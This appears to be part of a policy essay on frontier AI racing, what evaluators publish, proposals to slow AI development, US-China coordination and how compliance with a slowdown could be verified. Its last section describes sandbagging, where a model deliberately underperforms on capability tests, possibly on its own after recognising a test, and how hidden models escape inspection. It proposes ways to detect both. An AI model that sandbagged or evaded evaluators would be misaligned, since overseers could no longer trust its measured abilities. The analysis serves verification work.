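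Another recent model, by Fudenberg and Koh, nearly reverses the 2013 conclusion. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. That makes sense, because a firm in a repeated race can respond to its rival's last move only if it can see that move. In the 2013 model the teams choose only once, so secrecy can't undermine restraint in this way.

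The danger of publication therefore depends mostly on whether a small lead decides the race, how hostile the rivals are, and whether they can make agreements. The leading AI companies are close together, which is the bad case in these models. But several of them make money at once and the lead changes hands, so a few weeks' advantage doesn't yet seem decisive, and publishing a ranking is probably a modest risk. The risk would be larger if AI systems sped up AI research enough for a small lead to keep growing and become decisive.

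The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fits AI poorly, since every company that trains a dangerous model adds risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that competitors become less careful, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. In their model, when neither side knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses 45% less safety if both sides' precautions count equally than if only the winner's precautions count (as long as neither would otherwise have chosen total safety).

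"Information" in the models means information about capability, so none of these results is a reason to hide how well safeguards work. A company that learns its rival has strong safeguards has less reason to fear that its own caution will make it lose the race.

### Choosing what to publish

An assessor can limit what competitors learn without keeping the public completely in the dark. The main options reveal quite different things:

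| Format | Example | What the public learns | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named scores | ARC Prize's 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra | Which model did better and by how much | Their own position and a target to beat |
| Anonymised trends | METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Whether the field has a problem and whether it is getting worse | Little about one company, unless very few took part |
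| Threshold verdict without detail | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra | That the model needs the strictest safeguards | That this level is reachable |
| Delayed release | The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI | Results that may already be out of date | Less about current models |
| Confidential report to a government | Unpublished tests by the American institute | Little or nothing | Nothing, unless it leaks |

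Named scores are the most useful format for customers and outside researchers, who can check them for mistakes. Publishing them for a released model reveals little to rivals, who can buy access and run the test themselves. The race models apply more strongly to scores for unreleased models, which competitors could not have obtained on their own.

Anonymised results can still reveal a company's score to its rivals. If a report gives an average score of 60 for two companies, the one that scored 50 can work out that the other scored 70. With four companies, each can work out only the average of the other three. METR's report gave no such averages, which better protected the companies' confidential information.

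A verdict on a threshold hides the size of a lead. If the threshold is 50%, models that score 51% and 95% get the same verdict. The date can still give the lead away, though. If an assessor announces that one company crossed the threshold in March and another in May, everyone knows the lag. Publishing all the verdicts together every quarter would hide much of this, except when a dangerous result can't wait. (OpenAI's own announcement about Astra came with other information about the model, so it revealed more than the verdict.)

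Delaying publication makes results less useful to rivals and to everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI published their 2025 results about seven weeks after testing ended, about as long as the median leading model has recently stayed at the top of Epoch's index. A delay is easier to defend when it gives someone time to fix a specific problem, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, than when it only spares a company embarrassment.

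Confidential reporting suits details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for making a weapon. But it works only if the government acts on what it learns. The American institute has reportedly stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests have found problems or the government has done anything about them. A foreign company might also not trust the government with its secrets.

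A sensible default is to publish named scores and safeguard results for released models, and only verdicts for unreleased ones. The evidence behind a verdict should go in confidence to at least one other body that can check it.

### The proposals to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

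Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access to check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

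By December 2026 the first step had progressed the most. Anthropic had METR's researchers working inside the company, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. The second step consists of plans for a joint standards body and a voluntary White House accord. Amodei's November sequel discussed principles for legislation.

The companies that endorsed the idea may mean different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, released models would improve slowly while internal models improved as fast as before. That would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

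In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's progress could help preserve the leader's position. Even if the limit is a good idea, this is a strong reason for someone other than the leader to set it and choose who checks it.

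Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. On 1 September, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was 5.2 points behind the best American one. If American companies halved their pace to 7 points a year and the Chinese developer continued at 14, it would catch up in about nine months. It might take longer, since a follower can learn less from leaders who release less. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants would probably require China's cooperation.

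So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both sides' accounts of their September agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it one on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders met again in November that he also expected the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

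Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at that meeting in Shenzhen, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its claim needs confirmation from either government.

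Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each country would first have to require its large companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to assign technical staff and agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The race models would predict the same difficulty.

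### What an evaluator would have to verify

An agreement to slow down could set rules for what models can do, how companies train them, or how companies protect them. Checking compliance with each kind of rule requires different evidence.

Capability is hard to measure precisely enough for an agreement to limit it, even though it seems the most natural thing to limit. Suppose companies agree to improve by no more than 7 points a year on Epoch's index, half the recent rate, and one company secretly continues at 14. Scores for the best models have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way. If the errors at the start and end are independent, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false accusation, the evaluator would need about 11 months to have an 80% chance of catching the company. Some of the error may cancel when the evaluator compares two models from one developer, which would shorten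 the wait, but the company might still have trained several new models by then. The evaluator also has to test the company's best internal model, even if it is only partly trained.

Training leaves evidence before there is a finished model to test. An evaluator can list a company's chips and check how they were used. For example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the logs account for only 200 million, the remaining 16 million would be enough to run about 7,400 chips for the whole period. The evaluator can then judge whether that is enough for a training run that the agreement forbids. Since a company could record training as customer service, the evaluator should also compare the logs with customer traffic and electricity use. A limit on chip-hours alone would not account for gains from better training methods, so the evaluator still needs to test the resulting models.

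An evaluator checking safeguards has to confirm that the protections it tested are the ones in use. To do so, it must attack the live system, compare the version on randomly chosen servers with the one it tested, and check which customers and employees are exempt from the filters. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check at "the level of nuts and bolts" whether companies follow their stated practices, and checking safeguards requires that level of detail.

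Tests of released models can establish only a small part of this. They can prove that a company has broken a limit, if the model it sells is too capable or too easy to misuse, but not that it has kept one, because the company may have a better model it hasn't released. Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it trailed OpenAI on public scores. These tests also don't show whether a new training run is under way or how the company supervises its own agents.

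The same problem would limit any check between the United States and China. American evaluators can download Chinese open-weight models and study them in detail, and Chinese evaluators can at least buy access to many American ones. Neither group can see the other country's training runs that way, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories soon. Evaluators from both countries could start by running the same tests on the same released models to find out whether they can agree on a measurement.

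### Hidden models and deliberate failure

A company or country that wants to cheat can hide a model from evaluators. The Soviet biological weapons programme operated in closed cities that most maps left out, and South Africa assembled nuclear weapons while refusing international inspection of its reactors. The refusal made the United States suspicious enough to stop selling South Africa nuclear fuel, but did not reveal how far the programme had got.

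Random inspections help if they are frequent enough. Suppose a company has ten data centres and hides a three-month training run in one of them. An evaluator who inspects one centre at random each month has a 27% chance of visiting the right one before the run ends. Inspecting three a month raises the chance to 66%. This works only if the company has declared all ten, so the evaluator also needs sales records from chip makers and cloud providers, and private interviews with staff.

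The other way to cheat is to give the evaluator the real model but make it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies currently have good reason to want high scores. Under a limit on capability they would want low ones, so evaluators would have to look for tuning that lowers scores instead of tuning that raises them. If the limit is 60% and a model can solve 80% of the tasks, it only has to fail a quarter of the tasks it can solve to stay within the limit. The developer could train it to do this, or the model might do it without being told to if it recognised the test and acted to get a particular result.

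An evaluator can look for implausible failures, such as solving hard problems but missing easy ones of the same type. They can also test earlier checkpoints, since a sudden drop in score late in training needs an explanation. The strongest check is probably to retrain a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises far more than so little training should allow, the model likely had the ability already. Retraining requires access to the weights or the developer's close cooperation, and a model that fails consistently and plausibly might still go undetected.

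Checks that are sensitive enough to catch cheating will also flag honest companies. With four companies, quarterly tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 56%. If each alarm became public at once, rivals might abandon the agreement over a false one. The evaluator should therefore first investigate an alarm confidentially, with a fixed deadline, and then publish whether the company complied, broke the agreement or withheld the evidence needed to decide. The other companies need that verdict to decide whether to keep to the agreement themselves, and it reveals much less about who is ahead than a list of scores would.
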